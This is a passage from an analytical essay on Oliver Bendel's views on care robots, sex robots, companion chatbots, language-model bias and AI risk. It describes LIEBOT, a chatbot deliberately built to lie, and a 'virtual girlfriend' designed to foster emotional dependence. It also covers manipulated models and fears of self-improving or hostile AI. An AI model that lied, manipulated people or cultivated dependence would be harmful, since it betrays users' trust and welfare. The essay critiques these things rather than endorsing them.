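More recently, for *Small Talk with a Robot Reduces Stress and Improves Mood*, Kühne, Klöffel, Bendel and colleagues (2025) recruited 98 people online and put them under stress with the Stroop task, in which participants typically have to name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. One group then made scripted small talk with a simulated Nao robot, another listened to the same robot tell a neutral story, and a control group did neither.

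Both the conversation and the story reduced stress. The study found only "a tendency" towards a stronger effect of small talk, which is weak evidence that conversation itself is what helps, since a robot reading aloud did nearly as well. Small talk did, however, maintain people's positive feelings and reduce negative ones. The benefits were greater among participants who were more stressed after the colour-naming test and less evident among those with chronically elevated stress. This matters for care homes, where many residents have lasting troubles.

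With roughly 33 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between talking and listening. It had no group that chatted with a person, so it cannot show whether the robot is a good substitute for one. A single session also cannot show whether people form a lasting attachment to a robot, come to depend on it, see their friends less or tire of it after a fortnight. To find out, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who had no robot. The result is consistent with Bendel's more modest claim, that a robot can do someone good for a while, but the experiment does not test his forecast about love.

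### Sex robots and love dolls

Love dolls are realistic successors to the blow-up doll, and sex robots add speech and some movement, mostly of the head. *Sex Robots Can't Automate Emotional Intimacy*, Bergado's interview with Bendel for the American magazine *Inverse*, appears to date from early 2017 and introduces him as someone who sees these machines as "tools". Bergado chose the word, but it fits Bendel's answers. Bendel said that most buyers would be content with simple machines that have no consciousness, memory or capacity for suffering, and he called them "special service robots". He expected sex robots to remain a niche product and thought virtual reality combined with sex toys would be the bigger business.

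He saw little need for regulation. He said adults may do what they want as long as they do not affect or disturb others in extreme ways. His one exception was child-like robots in brothels, which he said should "perhaps" be banned. He did not explain why the ban would cover only brothels, though a concern that such robots encourage child abuse would also apply to their use at home.

In another answer, more surprising from a specialist in information ethics, Bendel recommended research into convincing voices and mentioned software that could give the robot the voice of "your partner or lover" after 20 minutes of recording. The published interview does not mention the consent of the person whose voice is copied, who could be a current or former partner.

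In an interview that *Die Welt* printed on 11 July 2020, Bendel discussed the language skills of sex robots. In *Talking to Harmony*, his summary of the interview, he wrote that owners who want a relationship are particularly interested in conversations of all kinds, and that Harmony, a robot from the American company Realbotix, could talk to them for hours "in a quite convincing way". Harmony's engineers were experimenting with GPT-2, a language model far less capable than those behind today's chatbots.

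In October of that year, Bendel published *Maschinenliebe* (Bendel, 2020), an edited collection on love dolls and sex robots. Its contributors include psychologists, philosophers and Kino Coursey, the head of AI at Realbotix, who wrote about his firm's product. In a journal article published the same month, Bendel listed places where researchers had hardly studied such machines, including prisons, the military and monasteries. He concluded that the machines can be beneficial, but that their use needs careful preparation and may sometimes be counterproductive.

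His most concrete proposal is to use care robots with sexual assistance functions in care homes. In a 2021 conference paper, he argued that they could enrich the lives of residents, who have sexual needs like anyone else but live in semi-public surroundings and may be unable to find a partner. The proposal combines his work on care robots and sex robots, and raises the problems of both. The robot would collect highly intimate data, and staff would have to judge whether a resident with dementia really wanted it. Using the robot in tandem with a carer would help little, because few residents would want a carer present.

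### One-sided relationships and the objections to them

Christina Weiß interviewed Bendel for *Playboy* at the end of July 2025, and the German edition printed the conversation over three pages under the heading "Sex Devices". The summary on his website, *Playboy Interview on Chatbots, Love Dolls, and Sex Robots*, describes "sometimes exciting but always one-sided relationships". The central claim of his commentary on machine love is that it is one-sided, which follows from his view that a person can love a machine but the machine has no feelings.

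If Bendel is right about machine feelings, such relationships are one-sided, but that doesn't settle whether they are bad. People have one-sided attachments to singers and characters in novels, and most come to no harm. Bendel therefore treats one-sidedness as a fact users should bear in mind and leaves the choice to them.

The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015, starts from much the same fact but reaches the opposite conclusion. She compares the relationship to prostitution, in which she thinks the buyer considers only his own wishes and treats the seller as a thing. Because a robot cannot refuse, she expects it to reinforce that attitude towards women and children. Bendel holds that adults may do as they like, provided they do not seriously affect others, but this does not address her objection, because she thinks others are affected.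 The dispute depends on whether men who use such machines treat real women worse, which neither of them can settle by argument.

Other feminist critics object to how sex robots are designed. Current models mostly reproduce feminine stereotypes, and in *Maschinenliebe* Tanja Kubes wrote about queer sex robots as an alternative. Maaike van der Horst and Anna Puzio argued in 2026 that more varied bodies are not enough and that designers should rethink sexuality and people's relations with technology. In her 2022 master's thesis, *Plastikpüppchen?*, which Janina Loh supervised in Vienna, Laura Battisti considered sex robots as a possible feminist technology. Bendel is closer to these writers than to Richardson. He contributed a chapter on changing gender and embodiment to the same book, and in his article on robot spies he had already asked whether it was appropriate for a care robot to look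 like a stereotyped nurse.

However, Bendel told *Inverse* that realistic dolls and less realistic robots should merge. An experiment he later published with Kühne and others gives some reason to doubt this. People rated pictures of robots online, and the more human-like a robot was, the creepier and less likeable they found it. Buyers of love dolls may well feel differently, but the finding is an argument for the less human forms that the queer critics want.

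The psychologist Nicola Döring, another contributor to *Maschinenliebe*, calls for research into how people use these products and wants specialists to help design them rather than leaving this to manufacturers. Her position seems the most useful of those here, because it would test Richardson's prediction and make Bendel's "careful preparation" more concrete. Bendel also wants research, but his public answers tend to cover only what the machines can do and what adults may do with them.

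### Chatbots as partners

In 2017, Bendel took a relaxed view of regulation because he expected sex robots to remain a niche product. Physical robots have remained one, but chatbots, which can equally be partners in the sense that interests him, have not. The Swiss broadcaster SRF has interviewed a psychologist about why more and more people love AI bots, and SRF's *Liebesbeziehung zu KI* describes the dangers as "immense".

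His website is more critical of one early example, the "virtual girlfriend" that the company Artificial Life offered on the internet around the turn of the millennium. Companies had noticed that users flirted with chatbots and asked whether they had a boyfriend, and Artificial Life built a product on that. *Artificial Life and the Virtual Girlfriend* (2026) calls the product "as visionary as it was problematic" because its makers designed it to foster deep emotional dependence in a one-sided relationship.

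This is a better criticism than one-sidedness alone because it addresses a company's decision. A firm that earns more the longer a lonely customer keeps talking has a motive to make leaving difficult, and neither Article 50 nor the alienation effect removes that motive. Regulators could forbid particular techniques, such as having a chatbot plead with users not to log off. Bendel identifies the problem but does not propose such a rule in these comments.

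In October 2025 the media reported that ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, was to get an erotic function. Bendel responded on his website with the post *GPT-AfterDark is Coming*. He predicts dirty talk by text and voice, and perhaps tips on using sex toys. He notes that ChatGPT, unlike the companion app Replika, has no avatar to make it "irresistible", and suggests that users will build one themselves if OpenAI does not. He also wonders whether the German version will use gender-inclusive language in its dirty talk. The post is funny and technically informed, but it does not discuss emotional dependence or how to keep children out.

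## Chatbots, humanoid robots and the dangers of AI

Reporters ask Bendel about ChatGPT and the dangers of AI. He has built chatbots since 2013, most of them small ones that his students programmed. He designed several to try out moral rules, and he still draws on them when he judges language models.

### GOODBOT and its successors

In 2012, one of Bendel's students typed sentences such as "I want to kill myself" into several chatbots, and most of them responded inappropriately. This led Bendel's group to create GOODBOT the following year. According to *A Look Back at GOODBOT*, a post on his website, the chatbot recognised users' problems and escalated its responses through three levels. At first it asked follow-up questions, tried to calm the user and offered help. At the highest level, it provided an emergency phone number.

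An invented exchange shows how this could work, though the split of the milder responses between the first two levels is a guess. A user writes that nothing matters any more, and GOODBOT asks what has happened. She replies that she has not slept for days and that nobody would miss her. GOODBOT moves to the second level, tries to calm her and suggests talking to someone she trusts. When she writes that she wants to kill herself, it moves to the third level and gives her the number of a crisis line.

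GOODBOT's weak point was recognizing users' problems. In an article for the IT magazine *Netzwoche*, Bendel (2018) explained that it detected problems only if users put them into words. It was also a closed system with a knowledge base built in-house, so its responses were limited. Such a program gives no help to a user in despair who writes "I'm fine", and it may give the crisis line to one who complains that an exam is killing him.

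Bendel planned a successor, BESTBOT, that would also watch users through a camera and compare their facial expressions with their words. If the two contradicted each other, it could move up or down a level. But GOODBOT had a general rule against spying on its users, and Bendel acknowledged that face and voice recognition together had enormous potential for abuse. He suggested letting users log in under nicknames, but noted that this gives limited protection because software can identify many people from photographs they have left on the web.

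AI still has difficulty reading emotions. In July 2026, Sahan Hatemo, an FHNW student, presented a study with Katharina Kühne and Bendel on whether AI models can tell genuine from fake laughter by sound alone. *Can MLLMs Distinguish Human Laughter?*, on Bendel's website, reports that several models did significantly better than chance, but that OpenAI's models classified most laughter as genuine. A chatbot with that tendency would be poor at noticing when someone laughs to hide distress.

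Bendel also considered having such chatbots automatically make emergency calls to the police. His website now describes this as risky and hard to do with millions of users. It adds that the other steps "still seem to be effective", but gives no figures on how many people call the number they are given.

### A chatbot built to lie

Another of GOODBOT's rules was not to lie. Bendel reversed this rule for LIEBOT, which his student Kevin Schwegler programmed in 2016. LIEBOT looked up a correct answer and then altered it using one of seven strategies. In the summer of 2016, it processed information from Yahoo in several steps and stated that Donald Trump was President of the United States, which he became the following January.

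With LIEBOT, Bendel wanted to show that people can build dialogue systems that spread falsehoods. He said his group also learned from the project how to build trustworthy ones, which seems more useful, since developers who know where an answer can go wrong can check it there. He also told Teachtoday that LIEBOT had shown a lying machine to be as corrosive as a lying person, but a prototype cannot show that. He would have had to measure how people's trust changed after they talked to it.

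### False answers and slanted answers

In *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines*, Bendel argues that LIEBOT in a way lies on behalf of its creators, because they programmed the intention into it. This answers the possible objection that LIEBOT cannot lie because it has no intentions. He also uses intention to classify the false statements of today's language models. If a model invents a source, which specialists call hallucination, he does not regard this as a lie in the strict sense, because there is no intent, or at least none that anyone can easily prove. If somebody has deliberately manipulated the model, he thinks it comes very close to LIEBOT.

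The distinction is sound, but users cannot tell an error from a lie by reading the answer. They would need to know what the company did, for example from its instructions to the model or its rules for training. Bendel offers no such evidence when he states later in the same post that ChatGPT and similar systems "pursue a political agenda".

Bendel (2024) was more careful in an academic chapter on text generators, *KI-basierte Textgeneratoren aus Sicht der Ethik*. He wrote that some of the texts they produce have a political or ideological slant, that bias can enter a system intentionally or unintentionally, and that his own tests could hardly be representative. He also pointed to a cultural bias, because most of the training texts come from the West.

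A small study that Hatemo carried out in one of Bendel's courses in 2024 fits the cautious version better. Hatemo gave Llama-2-13B-chat, an open language model, the trolley problem, in which a runaway streetcar is heading for five people and someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person instead. Hatemo had the model answer as eight characters, such as an Italian or a Turk, and collected 30 answers per character in each round over three days. The Western characters were more inclined to divert the streetcar than the Eastern ones, which Hatemo attributed to the training data. This is evidence of stereotypes in one older model, but not of what OpenAI intends.

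### Damage to German

Bendel's most detailed complaints about language models concern German. In *AI Systems Harm the German Language*, on his website, he mainly criticizes ChatGPT and the translation service DeepL for using gender-inclusive language by default. He describes it as a special language that most German speakers reject. He also objects that the two services follow their own rules instead of the official spelling rules, which come from the Rechtschreibrat, a council for all the German-speaking countries.

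Bendel's other examples are easier to check. ChatGPT carries English conventions over into German, for instance writing "Deep Learning Modelle" instead of "Deep-Learning-Modelle". DeepL once translated "Animal-Computer Interaction" as "Mensch-Computer-Interaktion", replacing "animal" with "human". In his 2024 chapter, Bendel reported that the editing program DeepL Write had failed his tests on capitalisation, whether to write words together or apart, and the official rules.

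These examples show that the programs made mistakes, but not how often, or whether a human translator working at the same speed would make fewer. Showing that the programs harm the language itself would require evidence that people who use them write differently afterwards. He made a related claim about education in a lecture reported by the Daimler und Benz Stiftung, where he said that pupils no longer learn to write properly and that university students are losing their individual voices. Many teachers would probably agree, but he offered this as an observation, not a finding.

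Unlike a missing hyphen, gender-inclusive language is a mistake only in some people's view. A company that makes it the default takes a side, as Bendel says, but so would one that defaulted to the traditional forms.

### Miss Tammy and moral instructions

Bendel influences language models by giving them moral rules in their instructions, a method he calls moral prompt engineering. His student Myriam Rellstab used it to build Miss Tammy, a chatbot that helps pupils settle conflicts. She gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, a collection of netiquettes, or rules of polite behaviour online. When answering a pupil, the chatbot can retrieve relevant passages from the collection and use them in its reply. The rules govern the chatbot's own behaviour, and it also uses them to assess what pupils write.

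In tests with 14- to 16-year-olds, Miss Tammy did better than the unmodified GPT-4o, according to *Taming the Lion of the LLM*, which announced the paper for a 2025 symposium. The announcement gives neither the number of pupils nor the size of the difference. GPT-4o was at least a fair baseline, because it already had its manufacturer's safeguards. Bendel's website compares the work to turning a tamed tiger into a house cat, with the warning that house cats can still hiss and scratch.

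Bendel complains that ChatGPT often uses gender-inclusive language despite instructions not to, even with paying users who have always excluded it. Since a chatbot can fail to follow an instruction about word endings, a school can't rely on it to follow every instruction about bullying.

It is also unclear whose morality the instructions should express. Some specialists in machine ethics, such as Susan L. Anderson, want machines to be more consistently moral than people and even to set us an example. Bendel told ti&m that he respects this view but prefers to transfer individual people's moral beliefs to machines. He has built a chatbot with a morality menu that lets users adjust its behaviour, and in the 2024 chapter he suggested that users of text generators could record in their profile what they want and can tolerate. He also called excessive restriction of these systems a threat. This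 approach suits adults who want explicit stories but not GOODBOT, because a user who is thinking of suicide might well switch off the rule meant for her.

### Robots that still fall over

A *Tages-Anzeiger* portrait photograph by Jaudas has the caption "Wir sind erleichtert, dass diese Maschinen doch noch umfallen" (we are relieved that these machines do still fall over). The caption gives Bendel's age as 57, which dates it to 2025 or 2026. Many people who watch videos of robots probably feel this relief, but it has more to do with pride than with safety, since an adult-sized robot that falls over can injure someone standing next to it.

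Bendel expects such machines to improve a great deal. In the February 2025 paper *The Universal Robot of the 21st Century*, he argued that a universal robot, meant to do many different tasks in places built for people, will probably be available in the foreseeable future. He thought it might become one of our most powerful tools in physical space, but also foresaw individual, social and ecological problems.

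His main reason is that language models can now control robots as well as talk. As he explained to ti&m, a robot moves around and records images and sounds, which go into the model. Its owner then gives it an order in ordinary language, and the robot carries it out without anyone programming the task first, much as an image generator carries out a prompt. He said that Elon Musk's robot Optimus was headed in this direction but needed a talented designer.

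More than 2,000 humanoid robots from over 660 teams competed in Beijing in August 2026. *The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), on Bendel's website, praises the kickboxing but points out that people were controlling the robots remotely. The tennis robots played autonomously, with modest results. The running robots set spectacular records but had trouble stopping. The post compares the robots' performance with that of the image generators of a few years ago, which were shaky at first and then steadily improved.

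That comparison may be too optimistic. When an image generator fails, it wastes a few seconds of the user's time, so millions of people can put up with bad pictures while developers improve the model. Robot makers cannot let customers find mistakes in the same way, because a robot that drops a pan of hot oil does damage.

Factory work tests humanoid robots better than kickboxing does. BMW announced in June 2026 that it would use the humanoid robot Figure 03 to sort vehicle components at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, after trials with an earlier model. Mercedes-Benz has been testing a robot called Apollo in Berlin. Based on such examples, Bendel's website describes general-purpose robots as "widespread". That is an overstatement, because sorting parts is one repetitive job in a plant that engineers can arrange to suit the robot. But the examples support his forecast that these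 machines would leave the laboratory.

### Manual work and office work

The factory robots are also relevant to his 2016 warning in *20 Minuten* about manual and office jobs. Moritz Hämmerle of the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering told the same newspaper, as Straumann recorded, that the most pessimistic studies put about 45 percent of German jobs at risk, while optimistic ones predicted around 350,000 additional jobs.

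Bendel gave no date, so nobody can say that he was wrong, but his emphasis was off. He put manual work first and office jobs second, but software began doing the work of copywriters and programmers while humanoid robots were still learning to sort parts. He recognised this in 2024, when he wrote that people had long considered creative occupations safe, but that this was no longer true of mass-produced and average work.

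He nevertheless told ti&m that if we let our tools do the work, there will suddenly be many more scientists and artists. The two predictions are compatible only if people can afford to make art that nobody pays for. The basic income he proposed to the German parliament would help, but he did not mention it in the interview.

### Who is responsible for a robot

In October 2026, Cologne police reported that a humanoid robot had allegedly been used to sexually harass a 16-year-old girl outside a fast-food restaurant. The robot's 16-year-old owner and a 19-year-old companion allegedly livestreamed the incident. In *Ist der humanoide Roboter für sexuelle Belästigung verantwortlich?*, published in the engineering newspaper *VDI nachrichten*, Ciupek (2026) asked whether the robot was responsible.

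Bendel told ti&m that autonomous systems cannot bear responsibility or guilt and that humans always do. It is difficult to find out which humans are responsible, he said, because a system may have hundreds of developers as well as managers, operators and users. *Robot Allegedly Gropes Teen*, a report on his website, accordingly treats the robot as an instrument. A key question in the report is whether someone deliberately controlled the robot's movements.

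He added for ti&m that responsibility would be simpler to assign if we did not use autonomous systems in some contexts. That may be right for cars, but it would not have helped in Cologne. If the robot was the model the website suspects, people can control it remotely, and a cheap machine under a malicious owner's control is dangerous even if it is not autonomous.

### Consciousness, feelings and rights

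Bendel also opposes rights for robots. He told Teachtoday that they have no moral rights because they lack consciousness, the capacity to suffer and the will to live. By this reasoning, a machine that could suffer would have a claim to moral consideration, as do the animals he wants machines to spare.

So a great deal depends on his claim that robots, lacking a biochemical basis, will never have feelings. Many philosophers of mind hold that feelings depend on how a system works, whatever its material. Bendel did not argue against this view in the interview. His claim also doesn't quite justify the word "never". He uses the term "reversed cyborg" for machines with biological parts, and according to his website, researchers in Tokyo have covered a robot's face with living skin. Skin is very different from a nervous system, but if feelings depend on biochemistry, engineers could in principle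 give robots more biological parts.

In *Machine morality reflects certain aspects of human morality*, an interview from the time of the pandemic, Bendel called the debate about whether machines are truly intelligent or moral "utterly superfluous". He sees these words as metaphors that have become technical terms. This works for intelligence, because an engineer can build a chess program without settling what intelligence is, but not for suffering. Anyone who denies robots rights because they cannot suffer means the word literally, so it matters whether robots can in fact suffer.

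Bendel is more specific about current language models. When the humanoid robot Alter3, which uses one of OpenAI's models, appeared at the Venice Architecture Biennale in 2025, he commented on his website that language models cannot create self-awareness. He did not give a reason in the comment.

### Never worried

Bendel told ti&m that he had worked in AI since the 1990s and had "never been worried in all that time". He called worry a poor basis for decisions and said he could not speak about the risks of AI in general because there are so many different systems. He seems to have made one exception, as his website describes OpenAI's deliberate interventions in German, above all its use of gender-inclusive language, as "particularly worrying".

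Bendel judges each use of AI separately. He would severely restrict facial recognition, which can be used to monitor public places and can cast suspicion on Black people if developers have trained it mainly on white faces. But he would not ban research on it, because it can help historians trace people. He does not want AI to select job applicants, even if it chose the best ones. He says generative AI can invent both poisons and medicines.

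The advantage of this approach is that it leads to practical remedies. A city can switch off its cameras even though nobody can switch off AI as a whole. Bendel has not provided a general test for where autonomous systems should not be used. His examples suggest that machines should not decide about human lives or pass judgement on people, but he leaves readers to infer this.

### The fear of losing control

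Some people worry about AI because they do not think it can be divided up in this way. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were concerned about how quickly AI is taking over its own development, a change that no single application explains.

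*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, also covers the subject, reporting on researchers working on AI that improves itself and could soon surpass humans intellectually. Bendel's method would be difficult to apply to such a system, because software that rewrites itself may no longer fit his description by the time he judges it.

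Bendel told kinofenster.de that he did not find the idea of a superior AI turning on humanity very realistic. "Before an AI system destroys us, we will destroy ourselves," he said. He also imagined that such a machine would be "hyper moral", since humans are the greatest threat to the planet, but added that he was against our extinction. The joke about self-destruction is not much of an argument. The danger from AI could be smaller than the danger from ourselves and still be large, and people could use AI to destroy themselves, for instance with the poisons he mentions.

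In the same interview he said that we were "light years" from AI that can solve every problem humans can. That claim holds up poorly now that one model can write, translate, program and steer a robot. He later told ti&m that there was "no question" AI could surpass human capabilities. He mentioned superintelligence there only in passing, and he does not discuss it in his website's 2026 posts on robots, endangered languages and EU law. His older remarks therefore do not show what he thinks of the latest systems.

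In a lecture in Stuttgart at the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Bendel asked whether we should abolish AI research or take generative AI away from people, and said that this "can hardly be the solution". Few of his opponents ask for such bans. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who supports a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said that artificial general intelligence should come only when its makers know how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts.

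Russell admitted in the same interview that "safe" is hard to define for AI but fairly easy to define for an aircraft. Bendel could take this as support, because people can usually say what would make a particular care robot or camera safe. But if nobody can say what would make a very capable general system safe, judging that system on its merits should lead him to reject it for now, which would bring him close to Russell's position. They differ mainly on timing, since Russell wants developers to prove a system is safe before they build it, while Bendel assesses systems once there is something to describe.

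### Mühlhoff's political critique

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff of the University of Osnabrück sees different dangers. Mühlhoff (2026) summarises his 8 November 2026 conversation on the Swiss television programme *Sternstunde Philosophie* in *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*. He spoke about technology companies' growing entanglement with the state, AI as a technology for sorting people, and fascist tendencies among influential figures in AI.

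Bendel shares some of these concerns. He objects to machines that sort job applicants, and his Stuttgart lecture listed surveillance and the power of corporations among the risks. But he lists those two risks alongside copyright and electricity consumption, while for Mühlhoff they are the centre of the problem. Suppose a government buys three programs from the same company, one to check benefit claims, one to screen visa applications and one to help the police. A committee that followed Bendel's method might find each of them acceptable with some restrictions. It would have no occasion to ask whether one company should know so much about so many people, or what a less democratic government could do with the result.

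Mühlhoff's approach has the opposite weakness. It is little help in deciding whether a hospital should buy a particular diagnostic program, and a charge as grave as fascism needs proof about particular people and companies.

In the 2024 chapter, Bendel's remedy for corporate power is competition from open-source text generators, which he expects to reduce the big companies' market power and our dependence on them. This would help a school that wants a chatbot without gender-inclusive language, but it would not stop a state from sorting its citizens, since the state could use the open-source software too.
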